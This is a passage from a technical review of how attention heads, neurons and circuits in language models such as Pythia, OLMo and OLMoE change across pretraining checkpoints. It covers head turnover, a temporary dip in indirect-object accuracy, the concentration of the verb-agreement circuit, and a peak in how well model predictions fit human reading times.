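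The probe shows that the information was present in the model's activity at one time and later was not. It does not show that the model used the information, so it does not demonstrate a transient mechanism, but it is still the closest parallel to the small-model results. With real words, the advantage of reading the context also shrank during training, but much more slowly, and it shrank faster for common words than for rare ones. Similarly, stopping Singh and colleagues' runs on skewed data early could leave a network with both strategies. A large language model may therefore switch from using context to using memory one item at a time, starting with the most frequent, while keeping its general ability to learn in context.

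## Attention heads that lose their role while the ability remains

In the small models of the previous section, training replaced whole strategies. Public checkpoints of real language models show a more limited change, called turnover, in which the model keeps an ability, and often the method behind it, but the attention heads that implement the ability change.

Turnover among heads matters for endpoint comparisons because researchers often report findings about particular heads. Someone who identifies the heads behind an ability in a finished model may assume that those heads have supported it since it first appeared. They may also overlook a head that was important earlier in training but no longer is.

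### Name-movers and successors in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model had to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the others, it had to choose a pronoun that fits a name, make a verb agree with its subject, or finish "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

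Testing each connection separately would have taken too long, so they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method uses the model's gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a single connection carried activity from the corrupted sentence. It needs the same number of passes through the model however many connections there are. They then searched for the smallest number of top-scoring connections they could keep and still meet their 80% target.

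They also scored the heads in these circuits for several known behaviours. Name-mover heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", which helps with the task about years.

Once a model had learned a task, it rarely got worse at it, and the only marked decline was in the smallest model, on verb agreement. Individual heads, however, changed roles. In Pythia 160M, L4·H6 (head 6 in layer 4, counting from zero) became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Like the invented head P, it had a name-moving role only between the two endpoints. The main successor head, L5·H9, lost its role towards the end of training, just as L11·H0 became a stronger successor head.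 Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other heads compensate for a missing one, may have kept performance steady, but they left this for later work.

They then asked whether the model still solved IOI in the same way. In the finished Pythia 160M, the method has three steps. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this information to steer the name-movers away from "John". The name-movers then copy "Mary" to the output, while copy suppression heads push "John" down. For each step, Tigges and colleagues calculated

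importance = effect of ablating the heads in this step / effect of ablating everything that could supply the same input

The heads were chosen again at each checkpoint. A head counted only if it scored above 10% on the test for its role and ablating it hurt performance. The measure therefore follows the role even when different heads fill it. Importance was generally above 50% at every step, and above 70% for the name-movers and copy suppression heads together. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed. The larger models gave similar results, although they also used duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word to its earlier occurrence.

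Tigges and colleagues infer that an analysis of a fully pretrained model may also apply to other checkpoints. Their evidence supports this for the IOI method once it has formed. But they designed their measures around the finished circuit and applied them only to checkpoints where every type of head was already present. If a model first solved the task another way, these measures would not reveal it.

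The circuits' components were less stable than their method. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits using Jaccard overlap, the number of attention heads and MLPs that two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them, and smoothed the results over time. Larger models generally had steadier circuits, but the circuit for choosing pronouns sometimes changed considerably even late in training. Overlap with the final circuit trended upward but fluctuated between checkpoints.

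### Induction heads in three larger models

Xu measured turnover more directly by scoring every head at each of eight to ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The usual approach, which traces the finished model's induction heads back through training, leaves out any head that passed the threshold score of 50 early and later fell below it. It gives an impression of early stability because about two-thirds of the final heads already pass the threshold within the first 0.3% to 2% of training.

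The table compares each model's first and final circuits. The first circuit consists of the heads above the threshold at the first checkpoint where Xu identifies an induction circuit. The head counts follow from the overlaps and individual heads that Xu reports.

| Model | Heads in first circuit | Left | Joined | Heads in final circuit | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
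| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The sets are so small that a single head can change the overlap a lot. Pythia's L5·H7 scored 164 in the first circuit and ended training right at the threshold. If it had finished slightly higher, the overlap would have been 3/6, or 0.5. When Xu moved the threshold between 30 and 100, the overlaps ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. Other heads changed so much that the choice of threshold doesn't matter. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 to 3 (L7·H15) and from 156 to 1 (L6·H1), while L9·H8 rose from 25 to 165.

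OLMo 1B has the same overlap as Pythia, but in OLMo the first head stayed and two others joined it. The score of one of these, L12·H8, rose from 1 to 56. Xu counts at least three heads above the threshold at 23 billion tokens, but the three final heads do not all pass it until the last checkpoint, at about 3 trillion. Comparing the first circuit with the last therefore misses at least one other head, which must have passed the threshold and then fallen back below it, perhaps only narrowly.

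Xu also looked for an earlier sign that a head is becoming specialised, using the participation ratio:

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the head's output that lies along direction i. The ratio is roughly the number of independent directions the head uses. It is 1 if all the output lies along one direction and 10 if the output is spread evenly over ten. For L4·H4, the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's induction score was still below 4 at 1.07 billion tokens but had reached 172 by the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. In heads that later left the circuit, the participation ratio rose and fell with the induction score. However, the ratio cannot identify a head's role, because attention sinks and some general-purpose heads in the first two layers also have high values.

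### Heads that retire and heads that change jobs

A head that no longer attends in the induction pattern may still help the model perform induction. To test this, Xu ablated the heads that had stopped attending this way and measured accuracy on the artificial "A B" sequences. As controls, Xu ablated four to eight random selections of heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, where Xu reports it.

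| Heads removed | When the first circuit formed | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: the three that left | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B: the final circuit | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: the three that left | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: L6·H1 alone | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L10·H2 alone | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: those that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

By the end of training, all three Pythia heads had become attention sinks, and removing them did no more harm than removing random heads. An untrained network cannot perform induction, so these heads together were a transient mechanism. Someone studying the finished model would see three ordinary attention sinks.

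The OLMoE heads changed in different ways. L10·H2 became an attention sink and stopped contributing to the task, while L7·H15 and L6·H1 became duplicate-token heads. Although L6·H1 had lost its induction pattern entirely, removing it alone still lowered performance by 3.1 points, 5.5 standard deviations below the average for random heads. Xu's explanation is that the model has to locate the earlier A before it can predict B, and a duplicate-token head does that. The results for L3·H15 support this explanation. It had been a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never scored above 1 for induction, but removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

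A head can lose its pattern and still be part of the circuit. Xu's screen counts L6·H1 as lost although the head is still part of the mechanism, and it never counts L3·H15 at all. Only ablation distinguishes a head that no longer contributes to the task from one that now performs a different step of it.

Xu studied one training run per model, and only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, so the change could be due to its architecture, its data or chance. The finished models answer only about 4% to 5% of the test correctly. A loss of 3.1 points is most of that score, but when the score starts this low, one random selection of control heads can shift the result by several points.

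The low final accuracy also complicates the idea that the ability stayed constant. Removing Pythia's early heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so accuracy must have been at least 10.2% when the first circuit formed, more than twice its final level. The model therefore got worse at this test, which consists of random tokens with a single repeated pair. It still copies very well when the prompt gives it more to match. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested finished Pythia models on prompts that repeat a sequence of five random words. Every model larger than 70 million parameters predicted the next word correctly at least 92.9% of the time. The general ability to do induction clearly remained after the turnover, even though accuracy on Xu's harder test fell.

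### The spread of attention sinks

Some of these heads become attention sinks, which develop differently from induction heads. Xu found that in all three models, every head that became an attention sink remained one. Between the first checkpoint with sinks and the last, the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

Turnover among other types of head was much larger than the net change in their number. In OLMoE, the number of heads that attend mainly to their own position rose from 37 to 44, with 22 heads leaving the group and 29 joining it. Pythia and OLMo had slight turnover among such heads.

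Most attention sinks formed well after induction. OLMo had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of its heads until 264 billion. In OLMoE, the gap was at least 399 billion tokens, from its first public checkpoint at 20 billion to 419 billion. Pythia had both induction heads and its first sinks at 6 billion tokens, but Xu used no checkpoint between 1 billion and 6 billion, so they may have formed at different times.

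The sinks also spread at different speeds. In OLMo, they went from 7.4% of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint Xu examined. In Pythia, they increased gradually, from 10.9% at 6 billion tokens to 57.8% at the end of training. No model had sinks in its first two layers, and the layers just above those were among the last to develop them, if they did at all.

The spread of attention sinks does not force induction heads out of their role. In OLMo, the first induction head kept its pattern while about four-fifths of the model's heads became sinks. An induction head that does lose its role may become a sink as well.

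### From induction to function vectors

Some induction heads seem to take on a more abstract role during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*) tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. A function vector is a compact internal representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find the heads that carry it, they averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples, then inserted this average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. A head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

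Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had early induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads, but these scores declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. This one-way pattern is partly to be expected, since function-vector heads appear so much later.

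Ablating function-vector heads in the finished models sharply reduced accuracy at learning tasks from examples in the prompt. Ablating induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did little more harm than ablating random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. During training, however, accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so something other than function-vector heads must have supported the early improvement. Someone who examined only the finished models would miss this and could reasonably conclude that induction heads hardly matter for this ability.

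Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism that replaces it. They also consider that the heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention is now divided. They argue against this by pointing out that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harms performance. This shows that a function-vector head can be useful without a strong induction pattern, but the heads whose scores fell may still contribute to induction. OLMoE's L6·H1, for example, lost the pattern and still mattered. To settle this, researchers would have to ablate the same heads at the intermediate checkpoints.

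The result also depends on which ability is measured. Earlier research often measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. A finished model may therefore have replaced induction heads for one ability but still depend on them for another.

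### Role changes in factual recall

Turnover also seems to affect the recall of facts. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied OLMo 7B at 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens, and also at the end of training (2.7 trillion). They used 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*. For each word the model produced, they traced the contributions of the model's components backwards from the output and kept those above a threshold. They grouped heads by how widely each head contributed: to the sentences in general, to the names in them, to the answers for one type of fact, or only to the answers for particular facts.

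The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. General heads stayed fairly consistent, while the heads that served only particular facts changed most. At step 200,000 (838 billion tokens), the Jaccard overlap between these fact-specific heads and those in the finished model was only 0.2, although the model had learned most of the facts long before. It first answered 80% of the questions about places correctly at step 25,000, and 80% of those about people at step 70,000.

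This figure is weaker evidence of turnover than Xu's results. More than two-thirds of training lies between the two checkpoints, so the overlap does not mean that heads were changing roles rapidly at the end. The overlap also falls when the group grows, even if no head leaves. The group grew from 11 heads at the first checkpoint to 99 at the last, so even if all 11 had stayed, the overlap between those two checkpoints would be only 11/99, or 0.11.

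The definition of the roles adds further uncertainty. A head counts as serving a whole type of fact if it contributes to more than 10% of the answers for that type. One type, matching cities to countries, has only 14 facts, so a head that contributes to one answer (7%) counts as serving a particular fact, while a head that contributes to two (14%) counts as serving the whole type. A small change in one contribution can therefore look like a change of role. Hakimi and colleagues found the same overall trends with other thresholds, but they did not ablate the heads to see which ones the model needed.

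The MLP blocks appeared much steadier than the heads. This may be partly because each block contains many neurons, which could change roles without changing the block's label. Hakimi and colleagues also used a much stricter threshold for the MLPs, which may have made them look more general.

### How much of this could be measurement noise

Two circuits found in the same model can differ even when the model hasn't changed. Makou and colleagues showed this in fully trained Pythia models, using an automated search that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. They kept the copying task the same and changed only the words in the prompts, drawing them from one of four frequency bands in the training data or from a mixture of all four. They ran the search three times for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

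Even when two searches used words from the same band, their circuits often had fewer than half of their connections in common. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.795 in the 70-million-parameter model but only 0.478 in Pythia 1B and 0.385 in Pythia 1.4B. Yet when a circuit was tested on the data from another search in the same band, its accuracy was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on the data used to find it. Makou and colleagues conclude that many different sets of connections are sufficient for the task, and that each search finds one of them.

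An overlap of 0.385 between circuits from identical weights is close to the 0.29 to 0.33 that Xu found across most of a training run, which is a serious problem for any argument that rests on overlap alone. Overlap also depends on the search method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two methods to the same tasks in five finished models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods, EAP-IG, found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The fluctuations in circuit membership that Tigges and colleagues found, also with EAP-IG, could therefore be partly noise from the search.

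The objection is much weaker against Xu's results, because Xu scored every head on the same artificial sequences instead of searching for a sufficient set of connections. To estimate the noise in these scores, Xu also measured attention to randomly chosen wrong positions at five Pythia checkpoints. The 99th percentile of these noise scores was never above 2.1. A few isolated scores were in the hundreds, so a single high score could be noise, but noise cannot explain a pattern that persists over many checkpoints and agrees with the ablations.

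Makou and colleagues' data also suggest that heads are more reliable units than connections. In Pythia 1B, every induction head they identified belonged to the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. Most of the unstable connections appeared in only one condition, and only 1% to 2% of these single-condition connections turned up in all three searches.

The ablations are the best evidence that turnover is real. Removing the same three Pythia heads reduced accuracy by 10.2 points early in training and had no effect at the end. Because the heads were the same both times, variation in the circuit search cannot explain the change, and the comparison with random heads from the same layers controls for the general damage that any ablation does. Other heads might still have compensated for the loss at the end of training, which is known as self-repair. But removing the final circuit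 did reduce accuracy, so compensation did not hide the effect of every ablation. The three heads had also come to put 83 to 184 times as much attention on the first token as the baseline, which is consistent with their no longer contributing to induction.

Makou and colleagues judged whether two circuits differed in function by running each on the other's data, and this detected the difference in small transformers that they had trained to follow two different rules. Researchers could apply the same test across training by checking whether the connections found at an early checkpoint are still sufficient in the later weights. If they are, low overlap between the early and later circuits is weak evidence of turnover.

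### The stable level of description

Of three ways to describe a circuit, listing its exact connections is the least dependable, because different searches of the same weights find different connections. The set of heads is more dependable at any one checkpoint, but it can change during training. The division of the task into steps is the most stable, at least for IOI in Pythia, where the same kinds of head kept supplying the same kinds of information while the individual heads changed.

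It is therefore safer to infer an earlier checkpoint's method from the finished model than to infer which heads carried it out. Once a Pythia model's IOI circuit has fully formed, it is reasonable to expect the model to detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. But the heads doing the copying may not be the finished model's name-movers. In Pythia 160M, L4·H6 was one of the copying heads at 10 billion tokens, and a list of name-movers from the finished model would leave it out.

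Even at a single checkpoint, a description of which components perform a task may fit some prompts better than others. Li and Subramani found circuits for individual examples of a task at successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and measured how much of each circuit consisted of components that recurred across examples. This reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of pretraining. The result measures consistency between prompts, not turnover between checkpoints, but it means a small sample of prompts may represent a task's circuit less well late in training than early on.

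A stable set of components also doesn't prove that the method is stable. In the five finished models that Li and Subramani studied, circuits of heads and MLP blocks for different tasks shared many components. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit harmed that task only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks, which may do general processing that every task needs. A circuit could therefore keep most of its components between checkpoints even if the part specific to the task had changed.

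The importance measures that Tigges and colleagues used for IOI are less prone to this problem, because they test whether particular kinds of head pass information to one another. But Tigges and colleagues used them on only one simple task in one family of models. They warn that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, may not show the same stability.

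## Temporary dips and peaks during pretraining

A model's performance can stay roughly steady while its attention heads turn over. At other times, performance temporarily worsens, or peaks early and then declines. In Pythia, three well-studied changes of this kind begin within the first 2% of pretraining: a dip in accuracy, a peak in the number of neurons behind a grammatical ability, and a peak in how well the model's predictions match human reading.

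### A preference for the wrong name

In the IOI task, the model must name the person John gives a drink to. The right answer is "Mary", which has appeared once, and the wrong one is "John", which has appeared twice. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) compared only the model's scores (logits) for the two names. They counted an answer as correct if the correct name scored higher than the repeated one, so guessing gives 50%.

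The Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters all started near 50%, fell well below it, and ended close to 100%. The lowest points were 31.7% at step 2,000 in the 160M model, 29.3% at step 2,000 in the 410M model and 36.3% at step 1,000 in the 1B model. The dip does not show up in the 160M model's loss on ordinary text, which fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

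The dip recurred in nine more runs of the 160M model with different seeds, data orders or initial weights, which fell to between 14.7% and 36.3%. It also appeared with new names, hand-written sentences and names two tokens long. But a user would hardly notice this change in relative preference. At the lowest point, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts its top prediction was neither name.

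Dahiya and Blondin traced the problem to the second "John". When they replaced the 160M model's internal activity at that word with random activity of the same size, the average score difference at step 2,000 rose from −0.75 to +0.17. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.34. The activity at the repeated name therefore hurts the model at step 2,000, although the finished model depends on it.

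### Copying before suppression

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn and selected the heads whose replacement favored the correct name. In the 160M model, they selected 21 of 144 heads. They then tested the selected heads as a set on new names and sentences, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. The score difference improved by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

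These heads copy names. When the researchers changed only the heads' input from the first "John" to that of another name, the 160M model's score for "John" fell by 2.03 and its score for the substitute rose by 2.26. In a separate test, replacing the chosen set of heads improved the score difference by 1.09, while replacing each of 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers changed it by between −0.02 and +0.06. In another 160M model that the researchers trained themselves, the best of the 200 sets came within 0.003 of the chosen one, so the evidence there is much weaker.

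One of the 21 heads is L4·H6, which Tigges and colleagues identified as a name-mover between about 4 and 30 billion tokens. Step 2,000 falls at 4.2 billion tokens, so this head was hurting performance at about the time it took up a useful role. In the released 160M model, the contribution of the set as a whole eventually changed from harmful to helpful. The harm was temporary, but the set isn't a transient mechanism in the strict sense because its heads still affect the task at the end of training.

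The model recovers as another head begins to suppress the repeated name. In each finished model, Dahiya and Blondin picked the head whose replacement hurt performance most, then measured it at earlier checkpoints. The table shows how much of its attention at the end of the prompt goes to the second "John".

| Model | Head | Lowest point | Step 3,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8·H9 | 0.009 | 0.849 | 0.934 |
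| Pythia 410M | L12·H12 | 0.062 | 0.722 | 0.336 |
| Pythia 1B | L11·H0 | 0.014 | – | 0.527 |

Only the 160M and 410M models have a trajectory for this head. The 1B model has two points, which show that the head engaged at some time after step 1,000 but not when.

To test whether the head's late development matters, the researchers copied its final weights into the model at its lowest point and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy in the 160M model rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. The transplant closed 35% of the gap in score difference between the lowest point and the end of training in that model, and 68% and 41% in the two larger models. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads at once closed at most 11% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so that output was not just a weaker version of the head's later output. Other components also contribute,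 since the finished 160M model still gets 78% right when this head's output is replaced.

A researcher who compared only the untrained and finished models would correctly identify the suppressing head and find a large gain in accuracy. The two endpoints would suggest steady improvement from chance, with no sign of a period when copying made the answers worse. The gain would look even larger if the researcher used step 2,000 as the starting point.

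Pythia's checkpoints, 1,000 steps or about 2.1 billion tokens apart, are just close enough to show the dip. To time the changes inside the model, Dahiya and Blondin used their own 160M run, with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. Copying was measurably harmful by step 1,800, but a set of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. If the dip came at a similar token count in OLMoE, the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, would be too late to show it.

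### How general the dip is

Dahiya and Blondin report less evidence from other models. For Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, they report the effect of disrupting the repetition only at the lowest point and at the end of training, where the results resemble those in the smaller models. For two GPT-2 models from Stanford, they report results only at step 1,500 and at the end of training. At step 1,500, replacing the future suppressing head had almost no effect in either model, while removing the signs of repetition from an early layer helped.

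OLMo 1B was also tested at two checkpoints. It scored 43.7% at step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens, and 100% at the end of training. Replacing its activity at the second name increased the score difference by 0.04 at the early checkpoint but reduced it by 5.14 at the final one. The role of the repeated name therefore reversed, but this doesn't show that copying heads were the cause. It is also unclear whether 43.7% was the lowest score, because there is only one early checkpoint.

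Some other tasks show the same pattern. In a test of factual recall where a second fact competes with the right answer, accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7% by the end of training. In a year-completion task, replacing the model's activity at the starting year helped at step 1,000 but hurt at the end of training in all three main Pythia models. Yet the 410M model was already above chance at step 1,000, so the role of a model's internal activity can reverse without a visible dip. Verb agreement showed no such reversal.

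Why copying develops first is still unknown. Perhaps a model learns the common rule before the exception, since repeating an earlier word is usually a good guess in ordinary text. Two experiments are consistent with this. In the first, Dahiya and Blondin mixed IOI-like sentences into the training text of small models. When these made up 5% or 15% of the text, accuracy dipped below chance and recovered in all three seeds. At 30%, accuracy was already above chance at the first measurement after the start. Without any IOI-like sentences, the models never learned the task. In the second experiment, tiny models learned to repeat the last of three symbols except in rare cases where the first symbol came back, and all ten runs showed a dip.

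These experiments show that a common rule with a rare exception can produce a dip, but they don't show that this caused the dip in Pythia. Two small models trained only on web text developed a preference for the repeated name, but neither recovered strongly.

### Agreement first, a compact circuit later

In verb agreement, by contrast, the behaviour arrives quickly and the mechanism changes afterwards. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested pairs such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". A model scored only if it got both sentences right. Up to step 512, no model reached 2%, because they all preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, ten runs of Pythia 410M had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and Pythia 1B had reached 99.0%. They ended training slightly lower, at 91.7% and 94.8%.

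To measure how widely the ability is spread through a model, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated contribution at the subject word, then tested sets of the highest-ranked ones. Let G be the average log of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. A set of neurons gets two scores:

Necessity = (G − G_avg) / G

Sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

G_avg is the value of G after the researchers replace the neurons' activity with its average. G_swap is the value after they replace it with the neurons' activity on the other sentence of the pair, and G_other is the same log ratio when the model processes that other sentence with no activity replaced. The measure k50 is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons for which both scores reach 50%. In the finished Pythia 1B, G is 3.48 and G_other is −3.48, so a set of neurons reaches 50% on both scores if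 averaging its activity cuts G to 1.74 or less and swapping it brings G to zero or below.

The table gives k50 for Pythia 1B and four of the ten 410M runs.

| Run | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410M, seed 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
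| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In most runs, the mechanism was spread across many neurons when agreement first appeared, then concentrated into far fewer, most of which the model was already using. In Pythia 1B, the set had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, all of which were among the earlier 42.

Small differences in k50 mean little, because Yao and colleagues tested only sets of neurons whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them. With a 70% threshold, the count for Pythia 1B rose again at the last checkpoint. There is good evidence that the part of the circuit at the subject word shrank, but k50 leaves out the circuit's neurons at the point where the model predicts the verb, which matter more late in training.

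The head that carries the subject's number to the verb also changed, which is a case of turnover. Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. At step 2,000 in Pythia 1B, the main carrier was L15·H7, at 49%, while L13·H7 was below 4%. By step 18,000, L13·H7 led with 41% to L15·H7's 25%, and at the end of training the scores were 67% and 4%. The main route had moved two layers earlier, and most of the neurons involved had switched to it. The leading head also changed in six of the ten 410M runs, but it moved to an earlier layer in only three of them. It moved to a later layer in two and within the same layer in one.

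Yao and colleagues reduced Pythia 1B's final agreement circuit to 18 neurons and L13·H7, with a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. But L13·H7 contributed almost nothing when the ability appeared, so a comparison of the first and last checkpoints would find this compact circuit without showing how the model acquired agreement. Comparing only the model's behaviour at step 2,000 and at the end would suggest that little happened in the last 98% of training.

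The concentration is slow enough to follow with the six widely spaced checkpoints in the table. Pythia learns agreement itself much faster, between steps 512 and 2,000, and has only one checkpoint between those steps.

### Two runs whose circuits spread out again

Seeds 3 and 4 depart from the general pattern. In both runs, training loss spiked and k50 rose sharply at the same point, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability to make verbs agree. It relearned the task but finished with a k50 of 255, apparently because too little training remained for the mechanism to concentrate again.

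In seed 3, the mechanism spread out with no loss of agreement. By the end of training it had concentrated again, but in different neurons. None of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 was among the final 30. Seed 2's set also grew after step 50,000, from 23 neurons to 48, but kept all 23. The two runs look similar by neuron count, and only the lists of neurons show that seed 3 had replaced its set.

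An endpoint comparison of seed 3 would show a model that learned agreement and has a fairly compact mechanism for it. Testing its behaviour at every checkpoint would not reveal the disruption either. Only internal measurements close to step 83,000 show the mechanism spreading out, so a researcher whose checkpoints are sparser late in training could easily miss it. In these two runs, a researcher could at least have used the loss spikes to decide where to look, whereas the loss curve was smooth during the IOI dip. But seed 3 is a single run, and we don't yet know how often a mechanism changes this much while behaviour stays the same.

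### The peak in fit to human reading

People tend to read unexpected words more slowly. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it. To test a model, they predict reading times from word length and frequency, then add surprisal and see how much the prediction improves:

Fit = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

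Oh and Schuler (2023) found that this fit improves in Pythia models until about 2 billion tokens, near step 1,000, and then declines while the models keep getting better at predicting text. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, link the turning point to the rapid appearance of induction heads and of heads whose attention follows grammatical relations between words.

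They first tested whether the peak depends on the amount of training text, in which case every model should peak near 2 billion tokens. They trained small GPT-2-style models with various batch sizes. In three of four collections of reading data, the peaks came at very different token counts but close to when the specialised heads appeared. The exception was MECO, which has known errors. A model with no attention layers never declined, which also fits the proposal. However, a one-layer model did decline, and one layer is not enough to form induction heads, so those heads cannot be the whole explanation.

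The second test was whether the heads themselves cause the decline, in which case removing them should improve the fit. Aoyama and Wilcox removed one head at a time in five models at five checkpoints each, and compared the effect with how specialised each head was. In Pythia 70M at 2 billion tokens, removing the strongest induction heads did improve the fit to one dataset, with a correlation of 0.7. But over half of the models and checkpoints showed no significant correlation, and none of the significant ones remained so after correcting for the number of tests. The correlations also tended to have opposite signs in the Pythia and GPT-2 models. The decline therefore can't be attributed to particular heads, at least by removing them one at a time.

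For the third test, they trained two-layer models with an extra penalty:

Loss = prediction loss + λ × attention to the penalised positions

One version penalised attention along grammatical links, and the other penalised the attention pattern of induction heads. The grammatical penalty generally gave a better fit at the end of training. On the Natural Stories dataset, the fit levelled off or kept improving instead of falling. The induction-head penalty had mixed results and worsened the fit to MECO. Neither penalty fully prevented the decline in every case. Both also made the models worse at grammar or at using earlier context, so they may have preserved the fit by holding back learning more broadly. These results are still the best evidence that the period after induction heads appear matters, but they don't show what the models learn in that period that harms the fit.

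Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer another explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from how often short sequences occur. Pythia's predictions are most similar to those of n-gram models around step 1,000, which is also when they fit reading times best. Michaelov and Levy argue that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, which leaves little time to use the full context. Consistent with this, the frequencies of single words and word pairs generally matched reading times better than those of longer sequences.

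The two explanations may describe the same change. Heads that bring in information from far back in the text would make a model's predictions less like those based on the last word or two. But Michaelov and Levy's evidence is correlational, and they did not intervene in training.

Results from Chinese also limit how far either explanation applies. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on 30 billion tokens and tested 40 checkpoints of each. For news reports and encyclopedia-style passages, checkpoints whose predictions stayed closer to n-gram statistics fitted better after the peak. For a detective novel, larger models fitted better, and the n-gram account worked less well. Whether further training reduces fit therefore depends partly on what people are reading.

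When an English model becomes more humanlike during pretraining and then less so, the result of comparing two endpoints depends on how early the first checkpoint is. The finished model will probably look more humanlike than an untrained network, but it will look less humanlike than a checkpoint from just after the peak. Aoyama and Wilcox left out BLOOM because its public checkpoints probably begin too late to include the turning point.

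Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 (about 1, 2 and 4 billion tokens) are enough to roughly locate its peak. In the two-layer models, the specialised heads appeared at around 64 million tokens. Even checkpoints 1 billion tokens apart would have missed the whole rise, so Aoyama and Wilcox saved their first ten checkpoints at doubling intervals, starting at 500,000 tokens.

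## Features that exist only at intermediate checkpoints

Attention heads and neurons are easy to follow through training because each has a fixed location in the network. A researcher can look up head L4·H6, for example, in every checkpoint. Much of what a model represents has no fixed location. When Pythia 1B processes a token, each layer outputs a list of 2,048 numbers, called an activation. A feature is a direction in the space of these activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a plural noun. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping their directions, so one neuron usually contributes to many features.

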